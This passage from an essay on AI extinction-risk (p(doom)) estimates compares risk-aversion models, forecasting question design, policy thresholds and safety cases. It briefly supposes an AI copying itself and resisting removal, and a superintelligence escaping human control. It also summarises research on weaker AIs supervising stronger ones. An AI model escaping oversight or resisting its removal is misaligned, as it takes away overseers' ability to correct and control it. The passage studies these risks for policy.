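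| θ | Highest acceptable risk, as published | If people now consume 50 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5, because most studies of how individuals behave put it above 1. With that value, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover.

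The choice of θ matters more than the p(doom). Most quoted estimates are between 0.28 and 45 per cent. For anyone in that range, building the AI is the better choice under the published model if θ is 1, and not building it is better if θ is 1.5. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this sensitivity. They also doubt that people's attitude to ordinary financial risks shows how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

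The published figures also depend heavily on a less visible assumption, that people consume about 47,000 times the amount they need to survive. An average American consumes roughly $47,000 a year, so the model appears to set subsistence at about a dollar a year. People that far above subsistence have little to gain from more wealth when θ is above 1. If people instead consume 50 times subsistence, the acceptable risk at a θ of 1.5 is 8.8 per cent, about 30 times the published figure.

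These limits also assume that AI has already taken over, whereas the p(doom) figures people quote usually include the chance that it never does. Growiec and Prettner illustrate the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent with probabilities of 20, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, which imply a 19 per cent chance of doom given a takeover. That is nearly 70 times the planner's limit of 0.28 per cent, although the overall figure of 0.38 per cent is only slightly above it.

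The same mismatch affects Growiec and Prettner's calculation of what society should pay to remove the risk. With a θ of 1, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. They add that even Yann LeCun's very low p(doom) would justify giving up at least 10 per cent. But that calculation assumes that an AI, once it has taken over, has a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned and a 1 per cent chance of failing later, for a combined risk of about 2 per cent. The p(doom) that lists attribute to LeCun is below 0.01 per cent, and for a risk of 0.01 per cent the same formula gives about 0.2 per cent of consumption.

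That would still be more than $100 billion a year worldwide. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, and conclude that the world spends far too little. But they calculate the value of removing the risk completely, and don't estimate how much of the risk a billion dollars of research would remove, which is what a government deciding on a research budget most needs to know.

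### Asking about the effect of a policy

Instead of asking for an overall p(doom), the organiser of a forecasting exercise might ask for the probability that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2050 if governments sign a treaty by 2028 halting the largest training runs, and the probability if they don't. This removes ambiguity about the event, the deadline and the condition. But it doesn't give the forecaster any more evidence, and only one of the two answers could be tested, because governments will either sign the treaty or not.

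Even the difference between the two answers can mislead. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, doom has a probability of 50 per cent without a treaty and 25 per cent with one. If AI is easy to control, the figures are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent. The treaty halves the risk in both cases. But governments are more likely to sign after frightening accidents, so the chance of a treaty is 80 per cent if AI is hard to control and 5 per cent if it is easy. A forecaster with these beliefs should put doom at about 20 per cent if there is a treaty and 3.5 per cent if there isn't. A careless reader would conclude that the treaty makes extinction about six times as likely, when in fact a treaty is just more likely if AI is hard to control. The organiser should ask how much a treaty would change the risk, given the same AI systems and accidents.

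Forecasters could also give a range instead of a single figure. Among the AI experts in the tournament, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent, and an official can learn much more about the state of opinion from that range than from the median of 3 per cent. A range avoids false precision, but its ends are also guesses. It can also leave a decision unsettled, since the halt with a threshold of 1.2 per cent would be worthwhile at 12 per cent but not at 0.25 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasters to explain their method and evidence, as the tournament's participants did, and they advise policymakers to ignore surveys that report only aggregate numbers.

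### Statements without numbers

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that contains no probability. It calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever among the signatories. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the statement but call it "admirably blunt" because nobody could mistake it for the result of a calculation.

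The statement hides disagreements that would be visible if people gave numbers. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could sign it, and so could someone who puts it at 90 per cent, though they might want completely different laws. It also doesn't specify how much governments should do. Given how governments have treated advice on pandemics, one could give AI the same priority and do very little.

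Pollsters can also ask researchers about policy directly. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that 72 per cent of the 1,580 researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. They could answer without estimating a probability. The result supports a larger budget for safety research, but it doesn't show how large, and it doesn't support a halt to AI development.

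People tend to go back to using numbers when they have to advise a government. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton as saying that if he were advising one, he would give a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years.

### Milestones and thresholds

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which people can check within a few years, so forecasters can build up a record. But it is hard to choose a milestone that is both clear and important. In 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. An AI could pass those exams without being able to replace many workers. They suggest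 forecasting changes in employment or military spending on AI, though these are harder to define. Neither these forecasts nor forecasts of smaller losses, which organisers can also check, estimate the chance that people lose control of AI.

A government can decide in advance what it will do when AI reaches a given milestone. For example, it might announce that it will require outside inspectors once an AI can copy itself to other computers and resist removal, whatever anyone's p(doom) is at the time. Forecasters would then only have to estimate how soon the inspectors need to be ready.

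Before asking for any estimates, officials could also work out how high the risk has to be for a measure to be worthwhile, as in the table of four measures. They would then ask only whether the risk is above that threshold. The research is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.0012 per cent, so officials can approve it without deciding between estimates of 0.38 and 3 per cent. Setting the threshold first also makes it harder for someone who dislikes a policy to change the standard after seeing the estimate. The Metaculus product manager similarly wrote that a policymaker should ask what risk is unacceptably high, and worry less about the details of other people's p(doom).

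Thresholds don't help when the estimates fall on both sides of them, as they do for the halt. The thresholds also depend on assumptions about cost, effectiveness and the value of a life. In Growiec and Prettner's model, changing θ from 1 to 2 moves the threshold from 45 per cent to 0.001. But a threshold at least lets elected politicians decide how much risk the public should bear, which they have a better claim to decide than how likely extinction is.

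### Requiring developers to show their working

Engineers assessing a nuclear power station usually list the ways it could fail, estimate how often each pump and valve breaks down, and calculate how often several would fail together, rather than ask for an overall probability of failure. The operator then has to show that the calculated frequency is below a limit. The same approach to AI would require a company to describe how its system could cause a disaster and which safeguards would stop it.

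Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends examining how a catastrophe could actually happen. Its two writers, who have spent much of their careers questioning environmental predictions of doom, think extinction is the wrong standard for AI safety. They criticise a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads. Such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions, and a regulator who asked only about extinction would overlook that danger.

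This approach addresses the complaint that AI researchers know too little about viruses and power grids, because specialists could assess each route. It also gives the public steps to check. It works less well for the danger that Nate Soares describes, in which a superintelligence uses a method that nobody thought to list. Analysts would lack the kind of data that engineers use to estimate how often valves fail, because nobody has observed a superintelligence trying to escape.

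Max Tegmark proposed in 2025 that AI companies calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence before they build one. He called this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb. Some of Compton's colleagues had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of this was above about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

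Tegmark and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also published a model that might serve as a starting point for such a calculation. They treated supervision as a contest between a weaker AI and a stronger one, and rated both on the Elo scale used for chess players. In chess, a player with a 400-point lead takes about 91 per cent of the points. When the stronger AI had that lead, the weaker one supervised it successfully in about half of the debates they tested and much less often in other games.

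If companies did this, the public could examine their assumptions, and the people creating the risk would have to explain the number. Companies using the same method could also compare their results. But they would have to assume that success in a game shows whether a supervisor could control a superintelligence in the real world. Nobody has tested that assumption, whereas Compton's colleagues had physical laws to work from. Companies also have a financial interest in a low result, so a regulator would need someone independent to check the calculation and would have to set the acceptable limit before seeing the result.
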